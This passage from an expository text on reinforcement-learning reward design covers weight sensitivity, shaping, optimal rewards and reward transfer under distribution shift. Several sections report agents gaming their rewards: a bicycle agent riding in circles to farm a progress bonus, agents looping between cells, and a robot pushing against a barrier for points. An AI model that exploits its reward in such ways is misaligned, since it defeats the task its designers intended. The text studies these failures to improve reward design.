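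A reward function in this task is a list of four weights, one for each condition the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The total reward is the number of steps spent in each condition times that condition's weight, added up over the four conditions. The true objective is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives one point for each step when the agent is not hungry.

Booth and colleagues gave each number one of nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded some combinations that obviously made drinking forever the best policy, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the rewards by the total number of steps the agents were well fed during training. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings,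 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

The rankings were almost uncorrelated. Changing the discount factor gave tau values between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) gave 0.11. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] produced about 12,600 well-fed steps out of a possible 400,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,300 with 0.8.

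Some of the disagreement may be noise, because an average over ten agents is not very precise and noise pushes tau towards zero. But the differences remained when Booth and colleagues ran the most extreme cases 1,000 more times. The scores also include steps taken during training, so a reward can rank low because agents learn slowly from it, even if they would eventually behave well.

The researchers then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The participants tried about four rewards each. To check for overfitting, where a reward suits one algorithm but not others, the researchers used three standard algorithms to retest every reward the participants had tried. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easiest layouts.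 Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice on at least one algorithm.

"Clearly better" meant 20,000 more well-fed steps over 5,000 runs, which is only four more per run, and a participant who had tried several rewards had several chances to meet that threshold. Some gaps were much larger, though. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], not very different from the one it replaced. The size of the numbers may have caused the drop. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can greatly affect whether an algorithm finds that policy.

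### The same rewards with the food further away

Those results all concern changes to the learning algorithm or its settings. Booth and colleagues also tested a change in the environment by moving the food and water. They had asked for a reward that would work wherever the food and water were placed. For each submitted reward, they directly computed the policy that maximized it, so poor learning could not affect the result. They then checked whether that policy did as well on the true objective as any policy could.

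Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) passed when they were in opposite corners. The computer placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained an agent, so some participants may never have watched an agent in the hardest layout.

The reward submitted by participant P23, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], passed in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. On P23's four-by-four grid the food was three steps from the water in the easy layout and nine in the hard one. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but never thirsty, so it earns 0.5 on every step. The alternative is to walk to the food, eat until thirsty and walk back for a drink, turning round early if thirst strikes on the way. A simple calculation from the rules of the task gives these averages:

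| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the food before getting thirsty | 73% | 39% |
| Steps in a round trip | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| Steps spent eating | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| P23's reward per step, making trips | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| P23's reward per step, staying at the water | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the food is close (the easy layout), the agent earns more by making trips to it than by staying at the water, so it feeds itself. When the food is far away (the hard layout), the agent earns more by staying at the water and never eats, even though the true objective favours trips in both layouts. With the other three numbers unchanged, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty has to be below about 0.66 for the agent to make trips in the easy layout, and below about 0.32 in the hard one. P23 uses 0.5, which is low enough only for the easy layout.

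During the session, P23 had warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent might stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. Only 30% of participants mentioned reward adding up over time in this way. Far more (83%) talked about how good each condition was in itself and gave better conditions higher rewards. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, so it got a higher reward. This is a sensible way to grade a single moment, but the agent maximises its total reward over 200 steps.

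### A task in which most weights worked

Some tasks are less sensitive to the choice of weights. For *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), Selder, Kristensson and colleagues trained more than 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the fingertip's distance from it and, in some versions, a penalty for effort.

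Selder and colleagues conclude that designers do not need to find one special set of weights. In their tests without the effort penalty, every bonus weight tried, from 0.5 to 100, gave a success rate of 100%. Large bonuses only slowed learning, from 12 million training steps with a weight of 8 to 24 million with a weight of 100. Changing the distance weight between 0.1 and 10 also made little difference. Leaving out either the bonus or the distance penalty was much worse than giving it an odd weight, and success fell below 25%.

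The weights mattered more when the reward terms conflicted. Moving towards the button reduces the distance penalty and brings the bonus closer, so those two terms favour the same behaviour, but an effort penalty favours keeping still. With effort weights above 10, arms trained under three of the four effort formulas could not complete the task. In another task, the finger had to follow a moving target and could earn the bonus on every step. Bonus weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well there, but a weight of 8 made tracking worse.

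One recommendation is to start with a distance term and a completion bonus, and to add an effort penalty only if the arm trembles or moves erratically. In a test of this approach on a typing task, with a bonus weight of 30, the arm got fewer than 10% of characters wrong after 2 million training steps. An earlier method needed 5 million steps and a two-stage training scheme to reach that level.

This is good evidence that weights don't always need delicate tuning. It is less relevant to P23's problem, because Selder and colleagues trained a new policy for each set of weights and tested it on the task it was trained for. They also counted a policy as working if the arm pressed the right button, and some of the successful arms pressed the red one with the back of the hand.

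### Scoring the weights before training

Each turn of the tuning loop can be slow. Training one of those simulated arms took between 12 and 72 hours. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a way to get feedback on weights without training anything. An expert watches pairs of recorded runs and picks the better one in each pair. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient then measures how well a reward agrees with the expert. If there are no ties, it is

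(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / (all pairs).

A reward that agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6, and full agreement scores 1.

Eleven practitioners tuned the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. The weighted features include progress towards the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. All the participants watched 15 pairs of clips with the expert's choices, and they saw the new total for every run each time they changed a weight. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designers had seen the coefficient, and in 20% if they had not. The group that saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower.

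That is a large difference for one extra number, especially as the other group could have calculated it from the totals on the screen, but the groups were tiny. The 20% average and its reported standard error are what one would get if one participant's reward worked every time and the other four never did, so one more such participant would have doubled the group's average. The coefficient also saved little work. Participants who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, against 50 for the others. Agreement on 15 pairs also doesn't rule out substantial disagreement about runs that nobody recorded.

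Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a computer choose weights to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. With 148 of the expert's comparisons, the resulting rewards led to successful landings 70% of the time. This was about as good as the rewards chosen by people who saw the coefficient, and significantly better than those chosen by people who did not. The usual method of learning from comparisons reached 50%, though its difference from 70% could be due to chance. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they let the computer adjust only the weight on progress, using comparisons that favoured faster laps. It raised the weight from the default of 1 to 7, and the average best lap fell from 276 seconds to 271.

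In August 2026, Shi and Knox published a question-and-answer procedure that doesn't need recorded runs. They treat choosing weights as a feasibility problem, which means finding weights that satisfy every answer at once. Whichever way someone answers a question, some weights remain possible, so the answers can never contradict each other. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

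The drawback of that guarantee is that if someone answers a question wrongly, the procedure discards the correct weights, and no later contradiction will reveal the mistake. Shi and Knox offer proofs and algorithms but no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often people would make such mistakes or how much harm they would do.

Their framework also helps a designer choose features before weighting them. The designer draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others, and an algorithm picks the cheapest set that accounts for everything the designer cares about. The set can leave out a measurement if it accounts for all that measurement's causes, which avoids counting the same outcome twice, as in the example of collisions and repairs. But the method depends on a complete diagram. In the test flat, a designer might drop energy, thinking that cleaning mode and running time determine it,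 and forget that floor type affects it too.

### Goals or rewards for people without training

All of these methods produce a set of numbers. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) examined whether ordinary users would do better to describe the result they want. They showed people without AI expertise videos of simple tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and asked them to specify the behaviour in two ways. For a goal, participants ticked the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a grid of points, for example 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

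In the main study, 15 people specified three tasks each. They got about 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals. Many listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to show when facts stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a third version, 15 people gave points for facts alone, and both figures were 67%.

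People wrote rewards about as well as goals once the videos were clear, but rewards took more time and effort. In the main study, writing a reward took 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for a goal. Participants rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and 87% found goals easier.

These figures don't show that beginners are as good at this as the experts who struggled with the hunger and thirst task, because the beginners' tasks had only six or seven facts and no element of chance. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They also counted a reward as correct if it reproduced the behaviour in the video, in the same setting. P23's reward would have passed a similar test in the easy layout.

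## Rewards that state the goal and rewards that guide learning

The same numbers in a written reward often both define what the designer wants and guide the agent's learning. For example, a crash penalty represents how bad the designer considers a crash, but the designer may also lower it to get a stationary car to move during training.

Textbooks usually advise designers to reward what the agent should achieve, not how it should do it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise learn to take pieces and lose the game. Designers ignore this advice because rare rewards are hard to learn from. Suppose the cleaning robot earns a point only when it reaches its charging dock, and the route needs ten correct choices in a row among four directions. A robot that moves at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and it learns nothing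 from the others because they all score zero. Shaping reward, such as a small bonus for each step towards the dock, gives the robot feedback before it gets there. Most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used some shaping reward.

### How an agent can farm a progress bonus

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal.

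Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. A designer who wants the agent to learn faster might add 3 to the reward for every step forward. Alternatively, the designer can give each position a potential, a number for how promising it is, and add the change in potential to the reward at each step. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, and 9 at the goal, a step forward within the row still adds 3, but a step back subtracts 3.

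| | Original reward | Plus 3 per forward step | Plus the change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal from the first position | 97 | 106 | 106 |

Under the plain bonus, 107 trips forward and back earn more than going straight to the goal, and the agent can keep making them until the run ends. Each trip loses 2 points under the potentials, as it did under the original reward.

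Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor. The best policies stay the same whatever potential the designer chooses. To see why, add up the extra reward over a run, discounting each step as usual:

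[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s1), which the second subtracts. The second adds γ²Φ(s2), which the third subtracts, and so on. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s0) remains. (In the bicycle example, subtracting 9 from every potential would make the goal's potential zero without changing the differences.) The agent cannot change where it started, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's score and does not change their ranking. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training.

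Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Some other additions can still preserve the best policies, however. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives a method that does so even though the total extra reward depends on what the agent does. Giving a bonus only once, as Liu and colleagues did for each ring in the wiping task, also prevents farming, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus can still change which run scores best.

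### Why safe shaping may not speed up learning

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Many learning algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action, starting from an initial guess. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it that takes its initial guesses from the potential.

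The ideal potential for each state is the highest total reward the agent could earn from there. With that potential, the agent would only have to look one step ahead. Ng and colleagues ran a test on an empty grid where each step cost 1 and a move succeeded 80% of the time. They set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This is a good estimate if nothing is in the way, but walls can make it badly wrong. A potential that helps a lot therefore contains a lot of information about one particular environment.

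Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested two shaping potentials on a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. The agent could see only a small area around itself. It learned faster with a potential based on the shortest path through the gap than with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

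The deaths follow from the rule that the potential must be zero wherever a run ends. Elsewhere on the grid the potential was negative, so stepping into lava raised it to zero. Halfway along the route, that step earned about 0.5 in shaping reward, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole run the shaping total is the same whether the agent dies or arrives, so lava never becomes the best choice. But early in training, the reward for each step influences the agent more than totals it cannot yet predict.

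Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a plain bonus for progress, with no deduction for moving away. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. An agent could collect a discounted total of about 2 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. On a grid with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the narrowest view got stuck in loops and never learned, even with the better, shortest-path potential.

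Small changes that don't change the best policy can still affect learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective, depending on the agent's initial value estimates and the task's rewards. For a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based terms than with ordinary shaping, but that the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to the size of their weights. This lower sensitivity may be more useful than the gain in speed to someone choosing weights by hand.

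### The best reward for a particular learner

Ng and colleagues looked for extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. Singh and colleagues dropped that requirement and asked which reward makes a given learner most successful over its lifetime. Their definition starts with an agent, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments and a fitness function F that scores a whole life. For each candidate r, the experimenter draws an environment at random, lets the agent learn there under r, and scores the resulting history h. The optimal reward is

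r* = the r with the largest E[ F(h) ]

where the average covers both the choice of environment and chance events during each life. The reward that simply copies fitness is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward cannot do worse on average, and it may do much better.

In the hunger-and-thirst experiment, the environments differed in which corners held the food and the water. The winning reward, in full, was:

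| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

These numbers are an odd description of what the experimenters wanted. An agent that has just eaten earns twice as much if it is thirsty, a difference that has nothing to do with fitness. The penalty for thirst while hungry is the difference between −0.01 and −0.05, or 0.04. Singh and colleagues compared the best result at each size of penalty and found a narrow peak at 0.04. Only penalties in a small range around it did better than ignoring thirst.

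The negative rewards also help the agent learn. A reward function that gave a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent's initial estimates of each action's value were all close to zero. When an ordinary hungry step gives a reward of −0.01, each action the agent tries soon looks slightly worse than the ones it has not tried, so it explores. A reward of zero does not have this effect. Yet in a life without a fixed end, subtracting the same small amount from every step's reward would not change which policy is best.

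Their box-opening experiment covered 54,000 rewards, and agents in the version with late food lived twice as long. The follow-up paper by Singh and colleagues lists the winners for both versions:

| Agent's condition | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
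| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The agent and the boxes are the same in both columns, but opening a box while hungry earns a positive reward in one and a tiny penalty in the other. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since other reward functions may have performed almost as well. Both of the best-performing reward functions still give a hungry agent the highest reward it can get while hungry when a box is half-open.

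Both also give a fed agent more reward if the two boxes are open, which encourages it to run between them. This works well here because an open box has a 10% chance of closing on each step, so the agent would wait ten steps on average for a box to close and refill. Walking to the other box usually takes less time. If boxes closed after two steps on average, waiting would be better, but the bonus would still encourage the agent to run between them.

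A reward tuned to help a learner is therefore tuned to that learner and to the environments it learned in.

### When an action no longer leads to the same place

Potential-based shaping is safe in any environment if the software computes the bonus from the state the agent actually reaches. It can become unsafe if the reward stores the bonus by action. In the bicycle example, each forward move gained 3, so a designer might attach 3 points to the action "forward" and −3 to "back". This makes no difference on the original row. But if someone puts a barrier after the second position and opens a longer way round to the goal, an agent that pushes against the barrier stays where it is and earns −1 + 3 = 2 on every push, and it can keep pushing indefinitely. If the software had computed the change in potential, which is zero when the agent doesn't move, each push would have earned −1.

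In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) analysed this failure in inverse reinforcement learning, where software infers a reward from demonstrations. A true reward and a shaped version of it produce the same best behaviour in the training environment, so the software cannot use demonstrations there to distinguish them. It may then learn a score for how good each action was in that environment. If the dynamics change, so that actions lead to different states, the score can reward the old actions instead of those that achieve the goal.

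Their remedy is to let the reward depend only on the state the agent is in. They proved that such a reward gives the right policy under any dynamics if three conditions hold:

- The true reward also depends only on the state.
- The learned reward produces the same policy as the true one in the training environment.
- The states of the training environment are all linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

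They also proved that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

The second condition is strict because Fu and colleagues assume that an agent sometimes chooses inferior actions, but chooses worse ones less often. Two rewards produce the same policy for such an agent only if they agree, in every state, on how much better one action is than another. A designer can't confirm this agreement just by seeing a robot do the right thing. The reward that P23 wrote for the hunger-and-thirst task depended only on the agent's state and produced the best behaviour when the food was close, but it failed when the food was far away.

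Fu and colleagues inferred rewards in one environment and used them to train new agents in another. In one maze, the way round a wall was on the left when they inferred the reward and on the right when they trained the new agent. Only their method with a state-only reward produced agents that reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could depend on actions encouraged the old, blocked route. In another test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A new agent trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forwards and scored 130, while the old policy scored −59. An agent trained on the true reward scored 316, so the inferred reward was only a partial substitute for it.

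Making the reward depend only on the state can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, their method scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 when the reward could also depend on actions. The restriction is also awkward for hand-written rewards. For example, the energy a cleaning robot uses depends on what it does as well as where it is. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, call the state-only requirement a strict assumption. They propose a reward that can depend on actions, but only through a learned description of states and actions that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible.

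### Removing the shaping after training

If shaping is there only to help the agent learn, a designer could remove it afterwards. A designer has little need to remove potential-based shaping, because it does not change the best policy and its effect on the agent's estimates fades as experience replaces the first guesses. The effects of other bonuses are harder to undo. A trained agent acts on its policy, so deleting a bonus from the reward function does not change its behaviour, and the agent on the bicycle would keep circling.

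More training without the bonus can help. Once an agent reaches the goal fairly often, rewards are no longer rare, so the goal's own reward may be enough to correct its remaining bad habits. This is a good reason to make shaping temporary, but the correction happens only if the agent still explores enough to discover something better. The designer also has to decide how quickly to withdraw the bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

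Some agents need the extra reward permanently. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent could not see a worm without standing on it, and it planned as if its current observation were all it needed to know, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. With a reward for eating alone, it got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the agent had not tried recently in the same place. With that reward, the agent ate about 409 worms. Removing the second term after training would return the agent to the reward that had left it stuck. An agent that could remember which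 corridors it had checked would not need that term, and because the term has nearly seven times the weight of eating, it could make such an agent waste time on actions that lead to no food.

Removing the shaping also requires knowing which part of the reward is shaping. This is easy if the designer wrote the goal and the shaping as separate functions, but much harder if someone tuned the weights by watching an agent. Suppose the designer raised the cleaning robot's dirt weight from 1 to 1.5, partly because dirt mattered more than expected and partly because the robot was slow to learn. Nobody can tell from the final weight how much of the increase to remove. A robot planning its route in a new house would then use the full 1.5, including the part that was added only to speed up learning.

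## Why weights that worked can fail in a new environment

A reward can stop producing good behaviour even if nobody has changed it and the robot follows it perfectly. The argument has four steps:

1. The designer tests the reward in a limited set of environments.
2. Several sets of weights lead to equally good behaviour there.
3. Some of these sets lead to different behaviour elsewhere.
4. The agent follows the set that the designer happened to write.

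This failure can happen even if the designer was careful and included every relevant feature. If the owner's preferences match different weights from those in the software, the designer cannot find out from the tests. The difference appears only when the robot reaches a place where the two sets of weights lead to different behavior.

### The cleaning robot on carpet

On the hard floor of the test flat, the robot chose Standard with penalties of 0.5 per minute and 0.3 per watt-hour. It would also have chosen Standard with penalties of 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose it moves to a house with thick carpet, where every mode removes less dirt and uses more energy.

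| Mode | Dirt removed (%) | Minutes | Watt-hours | Score with 0.5 and 0.3 | Score with 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 40 | 10 | 15 | 30.5 | 34 |
| Standard | 50 | 25 | 40 | 25.5 | 34.5 |
| Deep | 90 | 70 | 100 | 25 | 49 |

With the first pair of penalties, the robot picks Quick and leaves 60% of the dirt in the carpet. With the second pair, it picks Deep and leaves 10%.

Whether Quick or Deep is the right choice depends on the owner's preferences. An owner who thinks a minute is worth half a percentage point of dirt should want Quick, and would be annoyed by a robot that ran for 70 minutes. The reward fails if the designer wrote 0.5 and 0.3 but the owner's rates are 0.3 and 0.2. By the owner's rates, choosing Quick instead of Deep loses 15 points.

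With penalties of a per minute and b per watt-hour, Deep beats Quick on carpet when

90 − 70a − 100b > 40 − 10a − 15b, which simplifies to 60a + 85b < 50.

No penalties make Standard the best choice on carpet, because using Deep one day in four and Quick on the others removes more dirt on average, in the same time and with less energy. Of the penalty pairs that all led to the same choice on the hard floor, about 90% now make Quick the best choice and the rest make Deep the best, measured by area on the graph of a against b. The 90% isn't a probability, since designers don't pick penalties at random, but the split shows that two pairs leading to the same choice on one floor is little evidence that they will do so on another.

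A designer who wants Standard on the hard floor and Deep on carpet can rule out most of the pairs by also testing on carpet. But a penalty of 0.7 per minute with no penalty for energy passes both tests, and so does a penalty of 0.5 per watt-hour with no penalty for time.

### How much a test environment reveals

Researchers have studied this ambiguity mainly in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from an expert's demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear rewards whose features are known but whose weights are not. In any one environment, different sets of weights can produce the same expert behaviour, and no number of demonstrations there can reveal which of them is correct.

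The ambiguity is much worse for rewards that are not restricted to a few features. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider rewards that can depend on the state, the action and the next state. They prove that a reward can give every action the same average as the true reward in training, yet give any average at all in use wherever an action's outcomes have changed. Hand-chosen weights on three features leave far less freedom, since only two ratios are in doubt, but the carpet example shows that this is enough to cause failure.

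Observing experts who pursue the same reward in environments with different dynamics can reduce the ambiguity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which this reveals the reward up to an added constant. Two environments can be enough if they differ in the right way. But the guarantee is fragile when the reward fits the experts' behavior only approximately. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs two environments in which the agent's actions have almost no effect, so a wrong reward looks nearly right in both. In a third environment, where actions fully determine what happens next, planning with that reward loses about 4.8 points, where each step in the good state earns 1 point.

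For a designer, the number of test environments matters less than whether plausible weights would produce different behavior in them. A second hard floor much like the first adds little. Villin and colleagues automate the choice of environment. Their software first cycles through all the available environments, then requests demonstrations in those where they are predicted to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. But someone still has to supply the list of environments and the features.

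### Five things that can change

Carpet changes what the robot's actions achieve and how much effort they take. Even a small change of this kind can ruin a reward that has already transferred well, as happened to Metoyer (2026) in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. A computer searched for an intrinsic reward to help agents learn small grid tasks involving keys and doors. The reward treated events such as picking up an object as satisfying a need. On a task that the search had never used, agents did better with this reward than with the task reward alone or a standard bonus for novelty. Metoyer then added one action that reset all the needs for free, and trained new agents. On one of the original tasks, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, which was worse than with the task reward alone. This was an intrinsic reward, and the agents may have failed to learn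 the best policy. In Metoyer's earlier study of a hand-designed reward of the same form, agents stopped solving the task although solving it was still the best policy.

Something the reward does not list can also start to matter. The test flat was empty during the day, so nobody minded how loud the robot was. In the new house, the robot runs at night, and a 70-minute Deep clean wakes the family. The weight on noise was always zero, like the weight on lava in Alice's reward, but this did no harm in the flat.

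Features that rose and fell together in the old environment may not do so in a new one. On the hard floor, the three modes took 10, 20 and 40 minutes and used 10, 20 and 50 watt-hours, so a designer who disliked high energy use could have penalised only time and still got the right choice. In a house where rugs double the brush's power draw without slowing the robot, time is no longer a good substitute for energy.

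In a new environment, a feature may no longer measure what the designer meant, because a sensor misreads something new. If a cleaning robot measures dirt by counting the particles it sucks up, it counts loose carpet fibres as dirt and earns points for wearing out the carpet. The robot can behave badly even when the weight on dirt is exactly right, and changing the weights would only hide the measurement error.

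Finally, the owner's priorities may change while the house stays the same. If electricity becomes more expensive, each watt-hour matters more, and if the owner has a new baby, a dirty floor matters more. The reward can then be wrong even if it was exactly right last year, and no earlier test could have revealed the problem.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides changes differently, by which of five parts of the interaction shifts: the starting state, how the agent observes states, how software turns the policy into actions (which may change if the policy runs on a cheaper chip), the effects of actions, and how the environment produces rewards. It also distinguishes shifts that happen between training and use, during continued learning, or both.

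Their definition of a shift requires some difference in the interaction between agent and environment, so a change in the owner's priorities does not count. If the owner stops caring about energy and nobody edits the reward function, the robot's observations, actions and rewards stay exactly the same. Software that monitored only this interaction could not detect the problem, so someone would have to ask the owner.

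### Fixed weights and frozen behaviour

Fixed weights in a reward function fix its trade-off rates, but the robot's behaviour can still change. On carpet, the robot with fixed penalties of 0.5 and 0.3 planned again and switched from Standard to Quick, whereas a robot with a frozen policy would have kept running Standard.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases. Suppose that the owner's true rates are 0.3 and 0.2, and score each robot on carpet by those rates:

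| | Plans again on carpet | Keeps the policy from the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Designer wrote 0.3 and 0.2 (right) | Deep, 49 | Standard, 34.5 |
| Designer wrote 0.5 and 0.3 (wrong) | Quick, 34 | Standard, 34.5 |

Both frozen robots do the same thing because neither uses its reward any more. Planning again raises the score of the robot with the right reward by 14.5 points, but lowers the score of the one with the wrong reward by half a point. The loss is tiny here and depends on the numbers chosen, but it shows that replanning helps only as far as the reward is right.

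When the reward is still right, or nearly right, there are good reasons to keep it and replace the policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Stuart Russell with the point that rewards transfer better than policies, since even a slight change in the environment's noise can make an old policy unusable. *DrS* (2024), a method for learning rewards for robot tasks, relies on the same idea that retraining with the old reward can be more efficient than reusing the old policy when the dynamics change. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), a reward learned for Lunar Lander in still air also produced a policy that landed well in random wind. This is a counterexample to any claim that rewards usually fail when conditions change, though wind affects the difficulty of landing more than it affects what a good landing is.

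Wibowo and colleagues point out that a "frozen" agent, one whose neural network's numbers stay fixed, can still adapt if training taught it to use its recent experience. *Reward as Observation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which policies receive only their past rewards and actions and cannot see their surroundings. Changing the colours in a racing game had no effect on them. Without retraining, a policy trained on a two-dimensional track also drove in a three-dimensional version and along corridors scanned from two real buildings. Such a policy needs a correct reward signal in the new environment, so it would be very vulnerable to a faulty dirt sensor.

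An agent may fail to adapt to a new environment even when it can observe its rewards. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly, although its observations included the rewards.

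### How badly frozen policies do

Researchers have long worried that a learned policy will not suit a new environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose habits from an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a simple test in which an agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the bridge then moves by one cell. The task still includes avoiding the lava, so the reward is not the cause if the agent walks into it.

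In recent measurements, the size of the drop depended heavily on what changed. Wibowo and colleagues compare published results for one standard learning algorithm on Half-Cheetah, the simulated running task. The trained policy scored 5,751 without disturbance. Random noise in its observations cut the score by 84%, to 901, while noise of the same nominal size in its actions cut it by 34%, to 3,790. Noise in the rewards during training did no harm, and the resulting policy scored 6,812 in an undisturbed test. Equal amounts of noise are not necessarily equally severe, so these figures cannot be used to rank the kinds of change in general.

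Success under one change was also a poor guide to success under another, and no method was best under every change. In the CARLA driving simulator, a method called SVEA did slightly better in mildly changed weather than in training, but lost about 96% of its score on new road layouts. The CARLA losses are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores from published graphs.

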